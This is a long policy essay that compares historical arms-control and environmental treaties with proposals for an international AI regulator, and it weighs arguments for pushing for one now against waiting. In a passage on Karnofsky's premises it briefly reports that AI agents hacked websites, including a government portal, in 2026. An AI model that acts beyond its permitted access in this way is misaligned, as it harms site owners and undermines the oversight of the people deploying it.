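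By then little remained of the original purpose. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to the bank, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Eisenhower had wanted the agency to do four main things, but Fischer writes in *Looking back* that in 1957 none of them was likely to happen soon. Between 1952 and 1960 the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700 and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. Fischer writes that for nearly forty years the IAEA was "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race."

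The IAEA, which people now cite as a model for inspection, was slow to begin inspecting. The American, British and Canadian leaders first publicly proposed safeguards in November 1945 (Fischer, 2007, *Nuclear Safeguards*), but the IAEA hired its first inspector two years after it was founded and carried out its first inspection in 1962 (Davenport, 2022, *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency). Developing countries suspected that the great powers were using inspection to keep the benefits of nuclear technology to themselves.

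Then the interests of the two strongest states changed. In the early 1960s, and especially after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1964 and 1965 they worked together on IAEA guidelines for inspecting all types of reactor, and then on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace* dates the agency's far-reaching inspection role from 1970, when the treaty took effect. Before that, the agency was mainly a scientific and technical organisation.

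The states that wrote the detailed inspection rules in the early 1970s kept them light. Uranium suppliers won an exemption for raw materials. The rules did not define verification, and they required governments to share only the minimum of information. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had secretly worked on a bomb while a member of the treaty. In 1997 the agency's members responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The protocol applies only to countries that accept it, and Davenport notes that the countries that refuse raise much the same objections as in the 1950s.

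American experts warned in the 1940s, before the agency existed, that on-site inspection would not be sufficient. Governments were not willing to act on that warning until about fifty years later.

Supporters of an early start can point out that an agency with staff and a governing board already existed when the superpowers' interests came together, so the NPT could give it the job of inspection. Nobody knows whether that saved much time, since the two powers might have created an inspectorate in 1968 if they had needed one. Sceptics can reply that the compromises of the early years lasted for decades. Both sides can cite the historian Röhrlich's observation, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, that states adopted the instruments they were willing to accept, which were not the most foolproof ones.

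### Seabed mining and weather control

Maas cites the seabed rules as an example of international lawyers acting too soon. In 1967 Malta's UN ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the General Assembly to treat the deep ocean floor as the common heritage of mankind. Companies were studying potato-sized lumps on the seabed containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, and many governments expected a mining industry before long. Developing countries feared that a few rich states would take the wealth, while the rich states wanted secure licences for their companies.

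The Law of the Sea Convention, which states adopted in 1982 by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions, gave developing countries much of what they had asked for. It provided for an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners would have to offer to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and production ceilings would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. The United States voted against the Convention and refused to sign it, and most other industrial countries did not ratify it.

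Meanwhile the industry did not develop, because metal prices fell and mining at such depths remained expensive. In July 1994, four months before the Convention took effect, states adopted a second agreement. It removed the compulsory sale of technology and the production ceilings, and it gave the main industrial countries more power to block decisions. Most of those countries then joined, but the United States did not. The Authority issued its first exploration contracts in 2001, but by 2025 it had still not agreed on rules for commercial mining.

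The case fits the Collingridge dilemma well, since negotiators wrote detailed commercial rules for an industry whose costs and starting date they could only guess. American officials also objected to giving up technology and to being outvoted, and they would probably have objected in any decade. The delay did little harm because nobody was mining. An equally premature treaty on a technology that was already spreading would leave its use ungoverned while states revised the text.

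Plans to regulate weather control were even more premature. In 1961 President Kennedy told the UN that the United States would propose cooperation on weather prediction and eventually on weather control. Scientists never learned to control the weather on a large scale, so the worldwide regime that lawyers debated would have had almost nothing to regulate.

A narrower agreement did follow, after the United States had used the technology. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to wash out enemy supply routes with rain. The operation caused a scandal when it became public, and in 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty. The convention signed in 1977 bans only military and other hostile changes to the environment that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and it created no agency.

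### Battleships and the ozone layer

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how fast the great powers can agree to limit their weapons when it suits them. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could easily afford. Congress was reluctant to pay for the American ships, Britain was in debt, and voters were tired of war. Senator William Borah called for naval cuts in December 1920. The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921, and five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, less than three months later.

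The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the parties agreed not to start building new ones for ten years. Japan had wanted a higher share and accepted this one partly because the Americans and British promised not to fortify most of their western Pacific islands. The parties created no inspectorate. A battleship took years to build and was very hard to hide, so each navy could largely monitor the others.

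The Washington Naval Treaty worked as long as it suited its members. Navies turned to building cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The role of cruisers as a substitute matters for AI, because *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The naval treaty is consistent with that finding, since cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers could do some of the battleship's work.

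Substitutes also helped to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1981 governments in the UN Environment Programme decided to negotiate a treaty, but several European governments with large CFC producers resisted cuts. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore required no cuts. It was a framework convention, which committed states to do research and share information but left binding limits to later protocols.

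Two months after the signing, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the biggest CFC producer, publicly backed international limits. American producers already faced rules at home, so they had reason to want their European competitors bound as well. The prospect of regulation also made it worth developing substitutes. In September 1987 states agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The protocol took effect in January 1989, and in 1990 its members replaced the cut with a complete phase-out.

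When states signed the Montreal Protocol, researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Governments acted on a theory, early measurements and a vivid warning, so the agreement was closer to a preventive measure than to the response to the hole that people often describe. This counts against the view that a proven disaster has to come before states will agree to controls. The Vienna Convention had kept negotiators at work, so a forum and draft texts were ready when attention rose. Neither the forum nor the drafts would have achieved much if the largest producer had still been fighting controls.

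### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a secret Iranian plant for enriching uranium. Three European governments began talks with Iran in 2003 but reached no lasting settlement. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so the problem had grown much larger during the years without a deal. By then sanctions had also cut Iran's oil income, Iranians had elected a president who promised to get the sanctions lifted, and the United States no longer insisted that Iran stop all enrichment. An interim agreement followed in November 2013 and the full deal in July 2015.

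Iran agreed to enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years, keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and admit more inspectors. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted sanctions. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, explains that the aim was a "breakout time" of about a year. If Iran had decided to produce a weapon, it would have needed about that long, which would have given other governments time to respond.

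The negotiators also found a way around the veto, on which Baruch and Gromyko had clashed. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to prevent their return.

The Iran nuclear deal came into operation in January 2016, six months after the parties agreed on it. It could start that quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and had inspectors who knew the sites. This is the clearest case here of an existing body helping a new agreement start sooner.

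The end of the Iran nuclear deal had little to do with inspection. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The Senate had never ratified the deal, so a new president could leave it. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and that September the UN sanctions returned at the request of Britain, France and Germany.

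Brundage thinks it plausible that the crisis would not have happened if the deal had survived. He also points out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, and that Iran was bombed anyway. A regulator can establish facts, but governments still have to agree on what to do about them. Long experience with such agreements does not make them permanent either. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* describes the NPT as under strain.

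### The cases side by side

| Case | First proposal | Agreement | Working powers | What opened the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1944 (Bohr) | None | None | Hiroshima created interest, but not enough for a deal |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1920 | 1922 | 1923, with no inspectorate | The cost of the naval race |
| IAEA | 1953 | 1956 | First inspection in 1962 | The spread of nuclear technology and a less demanding plan |
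| NPT inspections | 1958 | 1968 | From 1970 | A shared American and Soviet interest |
| Additional Protocol | After 1991 | 1997 | As each state accepts it | The discovery of Iraq's secret programme |
| Seabed mining | 1967 | 1982, revised 1994 | Authority from 1994, first contracts in 2001 | Lower hopes of profit, then concessions to industrial states |
| Weather control | 1961 | 1977, for hostile uses only | 1978, with no agency | Wartime cloud seeding |
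| Ozone layer | 1981 | 1985 and 1987 | 1989 | New measurements and a change of position by producers |
| Iran deal | 2003 | 2015 | 2016 until its collapse after 2018 | Sanctions and concessions on both sides |

The wait between a first proposal and an agreement ranges from about one year to sixteen. The interests of the most powerful states explain this range better than the difficulty of the subject does, since counting warships and cutting CFC production both required large sacrifices. In the naval, NPT and ozone cases, those states came to prefer a common limit to continued competition, but in 1946 they did not.

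The table can't show how often a push succeeds. Five of its nine rows concern nuclear energy, and the same few governments dominate most of the others. Writers on AI chose several of the cases to illustrate a point, and proposals that failed with little notice are less likely to be remembered. People also judge a push "too early" in hindsight. If seabed mining had become profitable in 1985, the Convention might now look far-sighted.

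Nine cases are still enough to disprove some general claims. The IAEA followed the Baruch Plan within eleven years, so a failed push does not always rule out a second attempt. A weak body can gain strength, though this may take decades. States can also act before the damage is certain. But the cases do not provide an estimate of how likely a push is to succeed or how much harm a failed one does.

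### Where AI differs

Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies are developing AI and are likely to continue regardless of what governments do. Zaidi and Dafoe list this first among the differences that make nuclear energy a poor guide. AI also already earns money across the economy, while the commercial value of nuclear power was unclear in the 1940s. The ozone agreements are the better comparison on this point, because they required private producers to change their products. Those producers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep their customers, but a frontier AI developer has no obvious product to sell in place of a more capable model.

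Another objection is that the IAEA's inspection methods would fail for AI. Inspectors can detect tiny traces of the special materials a bomb requires, but Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that software has no equivalent. Brundage, however, expects the supply of computing power to be easier to monitor than the nuclear supply, because training requires advanced chips from very few suppliers.

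They are partly talking about different things. Chips can be counted like centrifuges, but a finished model can be copied, and inspectors who count chips will not find the copies. Röhrlich adds that the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology was not clear from the start. States had to negotiate it, and most nuclear crises were disputes about where it lay.

Great powers might also refuse inspections. The IAEA's most intrusive work has been in regional powers, and Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that the great powers have never accepted anything similar. AI could make them more reluctant, because a cyberweapon loses most of its value once others know what it is, while explosives still work after inspectors have counted them. An AI regulator would need access to American and Chinese developers above all, and the IAEA has the least experience with intrusive inspections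 in countries like these.

The incentives to stop differ as well. A country that can survive a first strike and still retaliate gains little from more warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The danger of AI is also harder to picture, because many of the worst fears still depend on theory and laboratory tests, whereas world leaders had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Even so, Röhrlich warns against the simple story that the shock of the bombings persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The first international nuclear authority came more than a decade after the bombings, which supports her view.

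The difference that matters most for timing is how fast AI develops. Foreign Policy's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023) draws too strict a lesson from the nuclear record when it concludes that building an institution fast enough to match AI's progress is "likely a pipe dream". For much of the forty years the IAEA waited for stronger powers, it was waiting for governments to want them, and the Washington conference took less than three months.

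But the naval powers were limiting ships that took years to build, and a ten-year pause made sense because a battleship built in 1922 would not be obsolete by 1932. Brundage warns that the equivalent of breakout time for AI could be months or minutes, and that nobody knows which. He thinks inspectors could feasibly track the world's ten largest data centres. Tracking the largest thousand would be much harder, as would noticing that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

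## Why do some argue against pushing for a body now?

Some opponents of a campaign for an international AI regulator object to the timing, while others object to the regulator itself. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Dean Ball, the main staff writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan, think governments know too little about advanced AI to make ambitious rules yet. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, expects useful agreements only after AI has caused serious trouble. Several academics would rather strengthen the bodies that already deal with AI than build a central one, now or later. The analysts Keegan McBride and Adam Thierer, like the US government, reject any binding international limits.

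Opponents of pushing for a body now would need different evidence to change their minds, depending on why they object. A reliable way to verify the size of a training run might satisfy someone who is waiting for one, but it would do little to persuade a government that objects to foreign regulators on principle.

### Ignorance and lock-in

In 2023 Karnofsky wrote about what governments could usefully do about AI, and he was nervous about most of the options. He was not discussing a global body, but his reasoning extends to one. It has three premises:

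1. People know very little about the situations in which decisions about AI will matter most.
2. Governments find it much harder than companies to drop rules and processes that no longer make sense.
3. Governments think mainly about developing powerful AI before their rivals do, and too little about dangers that threaten everyone at once.

He concluded that governments should avoid premature commitments and keep their options open. In the meantime they could hire people who understand the risks, fund safety research and gather intelligence on AI in other countries. Though cautious about rules, he also favoured work to build trust between the major powers.

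The second premise is stronger for an international body than for a national one, because many governments have to agree before they can correct a mistake. For example, states took twelve years to fix the seabed mining rules they had adopted in 1982.

Ball made a similar argument to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, in September 2025. Although he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, he worries that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones.

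Ball gives open-source AI as an example. If one AI company were worth $50 trillion, freely available models might be an important check on its power, and strict early rules could eliminate them. But Ball admits that open-source AI might turn out to be terrible. A regulator acting today would have to decide without knowing whether it will.

His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, lists three mistakes that Ball thinks early rules could make permanent. Governments could aim at the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real danger is concentrated power. They could choose the wrong tool, such as compute thresholds for models when they should be regulating companies. They could give the job to an institution that AI companies come to control.

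Ball accepts some regulation. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but in 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53, because the new "reasoning" models had impressed him. He judges a measure by whether it would be worth having under many different futures. An international regulator with broad powers would not meet that standard today, though a narrow agreement might.

One reply is that private and bilateral arrangements also become hard to change. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that voluntary technical standards, for example, can become compulsory when a law refers to them or when they become industry practice that no company can ignore. Governments are also forming blocs. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead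 of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Companies and officials will plan around such arrangements and then defend them.

So if states decline to create a regulator, other people will still make decisions that limit future options. Ball could answer that a company can rewrite its policy in an afternoon, whereas a treaty may take a decade to amend. That speed is an advantage when the policy is mistaken, but it also lets a company abandon a good policy just as quickly.

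David Manheim, who works on policy for catastrophic risks, replies that states can start talking once they share a clear goal, and can settle the details later. Governments broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war, then negotiated separate treaties on testing, proliferation and arsenals over several decades. Many treaties also include a procedure for updating their rules. Manheim accepts that locking in details is a risk, but thinks delay makes it worse by leaving negotiators less time to explore them.

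Manheim contrasts this with the pandemic treaty. In 2021 the members of the World Health Organization agreed that they urgently needed a legally binding instrument, but not on what it should achieve. He thinks the resulting text contains essentially no firm commitments.

Manheim's reply works well against people who say that talks are impossible until someone has designed the rules. It works less well against Ball, who is unsure about the goal as well as the rules. Manheim proposes the goal that nobody should build superintelligence until we are sure it is safe. But President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. While the leading AI power talks this way, negotiations over AI resemble those over the pandemic treaty more than those over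 the nuclear treaties.

### Does Karnofsky's advice still apply?

Governments have done a great deal since Karnofsky advised them to wait. OODA Loop's *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation* quotes Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, on the steps taken in the last months of 2023. The G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers, 28 countries pledged cooperation at a summit in Britain, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, February 2025) adds a network of safety institutes, the UN's Global Digital Compact and a binding Council of Europe convention. California's SB 53, the UN's two AI bodies and WAICO came later.

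It is too late to avoid commitments in Europe and California, so someone who shares Karnofsky's concerns would now ask for expiry dates and regular reviews there. No state has yet accepted an international regulator with power over frontier developers, so states can still follow his advice and avoid commitments at that level.

His three premises have aged differently:

- **Ignorance** has decreased. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks online, hacked into websites including an Australian government portal, and other developers reported similar incidents (Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026)). When Karnofsky wrote, most fears about out-of-control AI came from theory. But an incident can reveal a danger without revealing which rule would have prevented it.
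- **Stickiness** varies with the type of rule. Trump revoked Biden's executive order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. His administration also withdrew Biden's new rules on chip exports in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. A president can undo either alone, which is not true of a treaty with many members.
- **Competition** has become more important. In 2023 Karnofsky expected the competitive view of AI to dominate, and American leaders now state it openly.

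The third premise has the best evidence and is the biggest problem for an early push. Governments that want to win a race would write the regulator's rules and would have reason to use them against their rivals. Ignorance alone is a weaker objection than it was, particularly to talks that do not immediately produce binding rules.

### The claim that the great powers will not agree

Leicht starts from what governments want. In 2025 Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argued that meaningful agreements made before the arrival of very powerful AI are nearly impossible. His argument has four premises:

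1. No major AI power has a good reason to promote an agreement that the others could accept. If the United States wanted to change how companies develop AI, it could mostly do so through its own laws.
2. Governments disagree about how important AI is, so they disagree about what an agreement would be worth.
3. Verification is costly to the leading powers, because inspectors might need access to model weights, training methods or records of chip imports.
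4. Negotiations take years, and in that time governments will change their minds about AI and reopen earlier bargains.

Leicht concludes that advocates should stop concentrating on preventive institutions and prepare for narrow agreements made in response to a crisis. He does not oppose international governance, but he expects it to come late, piecemeal and under pressure.

Leicht supports the second premise with the example of the chip export rules that Trump later withdrew. They sorted countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to the best American chips. India was in the second tier, and EU members were split between tiers. Leicht would have expected governments that understood the stakes to bargain furiously, but he saw very little bargaining. His inference is plausible, but some governments may have stayed quiet because they expected Trump to scrap the rules.

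The EU's AI Act is his evidence for the fourth premise. It began as a technical law on consumer products. When AI became politically important, economic policy and security entered the discussion, and ministers and heads of government took over from specialist officials. They had little reason to trust compromises their officials had reached with other priorities in mind, and the law nearly failed. But it passed, so the example shows that changing priorities can disrupt a negotiation without ending it.

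On the third premise, Leicht grants that researchers have made progress on verification. He thinks their work has made it more feasible, but no more acceptable to governments that closely guard their best models. Technical solutions won't resolve those governments' objections if the objections aren't technical.

Roberts and colleagues also point to obstacles within international institutions. They distinguish this institutional dysfunction from problems that arise because no authority stands above states, such as mistrust and rivalry. After 1945, states created so many organisations that their mandates now overlap, and more countries take part in each decision than before. At least four standards bodies work on AI, so a company can choose the one that suits it.

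They also doubt that agreement on paper means much. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but in 2024 the EU was moving to ban facial recognition technology while China permitted systems that recognise ethnicity. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to implement it by the time Roberts and colleagues wrote.

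They would instead improve the existing overlapping institutions, for instance by having them share information and agree who does what. They compare this with climate policy, where the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009 led governments to rely less on one central bargain. Kerry and colleagues reach a similar view, calling consolidation "premature and ill-suited" to AI. "Premature" suggests that they might support a central body later, but they expect distributed governance to remain the only kind that can keep pace with the technology.

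Roberts and colleagues were too pessimistic when they saw only a slim possibility of creating several new AI institutions through a strong democratic procedure. Within two years, the General Assembly had created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote. But neither has any power over developers, so their creation is little evidence of whether states would accept a regulator.

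Schaake argued in her 2023 article that regulation must begin with national governments. One practical reason for this order is that international inspectors usually depend on national law for access to companies. The ozone agreements followed the same order, coming after domestic rules in the United States.

But national rules may grow apart while the world waits. The Bennett School (2026) in Cambridge suggests that governments could deal with this by recognising each other's rules as equivalent if they achieve the same result, such as letting people challenge a decision that an AI system made about them. This would reduce how much states have to agree on. Such recognition would help much less with a limit on dangerous training runs, because each state would want to know that its rivals faced the same limit.

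### What the American and Chinese governments say

The United States has repeatedly rejected a global AI authority. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior technology official, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI (Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*). He repeated this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The White House's official summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists "the rejection of global governance" as a theme of his speech.

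Trump himself took the same position that September, telling the General Assembly that the United States would not accept a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", MeriTalk reports. On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any form of globalist regulation.

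These officials do accept narrower cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, opposed global frameworks for AI but saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026)). In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

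China's position is friendlier to international institutions. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. When WAICO's founders met in July 2026, Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that technology companies should be subject to legal regulation and public oversight. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). In November, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Diario Correo's *APEC 2026* (2026).

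None of these statements offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese developers. China also risks little by supporting oversight while the United States refuses it, so nobody knows how China would respond to a serious proposal for inspections. Roberts and colleagues recall that in 2023 a Chinese delegate told the Security Council that American export controls were undermining the prospects for cooperation. China might therefore ask for chips in return for agreeing to inspections, which would make a deal harder for Washington to accept.

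### How Leicht's expectations compare with events

Leicht made several claims specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

| Leicht's expectation in 2025 | Events by late November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The United States will prefer bilateral deals to broad institutions | It rejected a global regulator and negotiated directly with China and with nine partners | Correct |
| A Chinese-led project without American backing will very likely fail | Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026, but it has no known power over frontier developers | Wrong about membership, untested on binding rules |
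| Middle powers care less and know less about AI than the two leaders | Brazil's president called for AI regulation at the General Assembly, and many smaller states joined Chinese or American initiatives | Interest has grown, with little sign of more leverage |
| Agreements will be narrow and will follow trouble | The incident channel followed hacking by AI agents, but no known AI disaster prompted the understanding on military decisions | Mostly correct |
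| Governments' priorities will shift faster than they can negotiate | The summits that began with safety in 2023 had turned to opportunity by 2025 | Consistent, though the summits were not treaty talks |

The first row is weak support for Leicht, because the American position was already visible when he wrote. The military understanding is more informative. Ball had guessed in September 2025 that human oversight of military AI was the most promising area for international collaboration, and about a year later the two leaders agreed on it. States can evidently agree on something before a disaster when the agreement requires little of them. Bessent described no inspections or penalties, so Leicht could fairly say that this is not the kind of agreement he called nearly impossible.

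The best reply to Leicht starts from his own premise that governments will soon change their minds about AI. If they will, their refusals in 2026 are poor evidence of what they will accept in 2029. The United States and the Soviet Union deadlocked over nuclear control in 1946, but by 1964 they were writing inspection rules together. Advocates could push now to influence the next change of mind, even if they expect to lose this year.

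This reply gives more reason to advocate for a body than to expect one. Priorities can also change for the worse, as they did between the summits of 2023 and 2025. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that the race for supremacy is preventing institutions for shared risks from emerging. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to talk to China, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). A push for a regulator with authority over both countries is therefore unlikely to succeed soon.

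### Rejecting a binding body at any date

Leicht doubts that the United States will accept binding limits, and *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that it never should. McBride and Thierer claim that American leadership in AI protects the country's security. They expect authoritarian states to ignore any agreement or cheat on it, so a treaty would slow only the countries that keep their word. They think monitoring could not solve this because inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which neither companies nor governments would grant.

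McBride and Thierer also doubt that states could agree on what "safe" means, given that people within a single country disagree about how an AI system should behave. An international limit on what systems may do could restrict speech that the American constitution protects. They still think it wise for countries to discuss AI safety, but they reject any formally binding constraint on American AI.

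Iran kept to its nuclear deal until after the United States had withdrawn, so the claim that agreements will "never bind illiberal nations" is too strong. But cheating is a serious worry, as Iraq's secret bomb programme showed. How serious it would be for AI depends on whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run in time.

Most advocates want mutual limits, but McBride and Thierer also write as if the United States would be restricting only itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, a researcher who campaigns for a pause in AI development. His plan never requires the United States to pause alone. Company leaders first agree to pause if others do, the United States and China then make the same conditional promise, and an international pause follows.

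The US government also argues from sovereignty. Kratsios told the Security Council that American legislators will regulate for the American people and that other countries should do the same for theirs. But some harms cross borders. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* gives the example of a pandemic that begins with a bioweapon made abroad with AI's help.

That example shows why countries need to cooperate, but not that they need a regulator. A supporter of sovereignty could favour shared intelligence, export controls and agreements between a few governments. Better verification would weaken McBride and Thierer's argument about cheating, but not the objection to foreign authority. To answer that objection, advocates have to show that a body could let national governments regulate companies themselves, as Trager's proposal to certify whole jurisdictions would.

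### The damage a failed push could do

Even if the great powers are very unlikely to agree now, it does not follow that advocates should wait. As the earlier calculation showed, an early attempt with a 5% chance of success is still worth making if failure costs nothing. The case for waiting therefore needs an argument about harm:

1. A push now will probably fail or produce a weak body.
2. A failure or a weak body will make it harder to create a good one later.
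3. This loss is larger than the benefit from the small chance of success.

The case for waiting depends mainly on the size of the loss. No study has measured this loss for AI, but there is some evidence about four ways it might arise.

#### A weak body could crowd out a better one

Once a weak regulator exists, governments might hesitate to create another organisation with a similar job. Roberts and colleagues warn that new institutions could fragment AI governance further and dilute the authority of each one. They have good evidence that mandates already overlap, but it does not show that a weak AI body would stop states from agreeing on a stronger one.

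Events at the UN so far suggest otherwise. A year after the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, Secretary-General Guterres was still asking for more, including a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The two bodies may have satisfied some governments, but nobody has shown that those governments would have supported a regulator without them.

#### Companies or states could capture the rules

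A regulator is captured when it serves the interests of those it is supposed to control. Roberts and colleagues think an IAEA for AI would be more likely to be captured than the original agency, because large companies stand to gain so much from shaping its rules. They argue that companies had already shifted attention from present harms to speculative ones before the British summit of 2023. Their source for this is an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which gives an informed opinion but does not measure the companies' influence.

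Experience with private bodies gives some support to Ball's fear of captured institutions. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it concluded that the partnership had failed to change its member companies' attitudes. In technical standards bodies, companies help write the rules and have the least to gain from strict ones. The fear is therefore reasonable, though no intergovernmental AI body has yet had enough power to be worth capturing.

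States might try to do the same. McBride and Thierer say that Russia and China have worked together on more authoritarian norms for the internet, while China accuses the United States of seeking to dominate technology. Each side would probably distrust any regulator the other had helped design, rightly or wrongly.

AI companies would still have influence without a regulator, since they already design most of the safety evaluations of their own systems. The risk of capture is therefore a stronger argument for rules on conflicts of interest, independent funding and outside scrutiny than for having no public body.

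#### A push could provoke a backlash

The idea of a global regulator seems to provoke American officials. In September 2026 Kratsios warned the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", as dpa-AFX reports. A campaign for a regulator could make such officials suspicious even of scientific exchanges and technical talks.

However, campaigners may not have caused this hostility. Leicht describes a wider change in American foreign policy, which has also damaged support for trade and defence institutions, so the administration might have said much the same without any campaign. The hostility has not blocked all cooperation either, since the administration negotiated with China in the same month as its speeches.

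Karnofsky's concern about competition suggests another kind of backlash. A campaigner who tells a government that AI could transform the world also gives it a reason to want the technology first. Roberts and colleagues report that some industry figures have used talk of an "arms race" to ask for more public money and less regulation. That evidence concerns industry lobbying, so it is still conjecture whether warnings from safety campaigners have the same effect.

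#### Advocates could spend their credibility

Politicians may stop listening to people who repeatedly demand something impossible or predict disasters that do not arrive. Opponents also use earlier campaigns to discredit later ones. McBride and Thierer, for example, recall that one media outlet called the first AI safety summit a "doom-obsessed mess" and that interest groups had promoted its fears. There is no good evidence on how many officials this persuades.

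The AI summits are the closest thing to a trial of an early push on AI safety. Leicht writes that Britain tried to make them a permanent forum for safety but lost control as more countries joined with other concerns. Britain's attempt failed by its own standard within about fifteen months. By the Paris summit of February 2025, Vice President Vance was trying to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity", in the words of Kratsios's *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

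The network of government testing institutes grew out of the first summit and still exists. Britain had asked governments to meet, study the risks and make voluntary promises, so the technical work could continue when political interest faded. A failed campaign for a binding regulator might leave less behind, because governments would have publicly rejected its central demand. Advocates can reduce that risk by asking for things that would be useful even if no regulator were created.

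## Why do others say the push should start now?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, want governments to start building an international AI agency now, with modest powers. Both worked on the UN advisory body that in 2024 stopped short of recommending an agency. Others who want to act now have different aims. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, would start with a small team of evaluators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants a treaty to prevent superintelligence. Several heads of AI companies also called for international action in 2026, but most asked for something weaker than a regulator.

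### Starting with willing states

Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, describe four problems that they think existing arrangements cannot solve:

- AI is advancing faster than governments can pass laws, regulators can hire staff or courts can decide who is responsible for harm.
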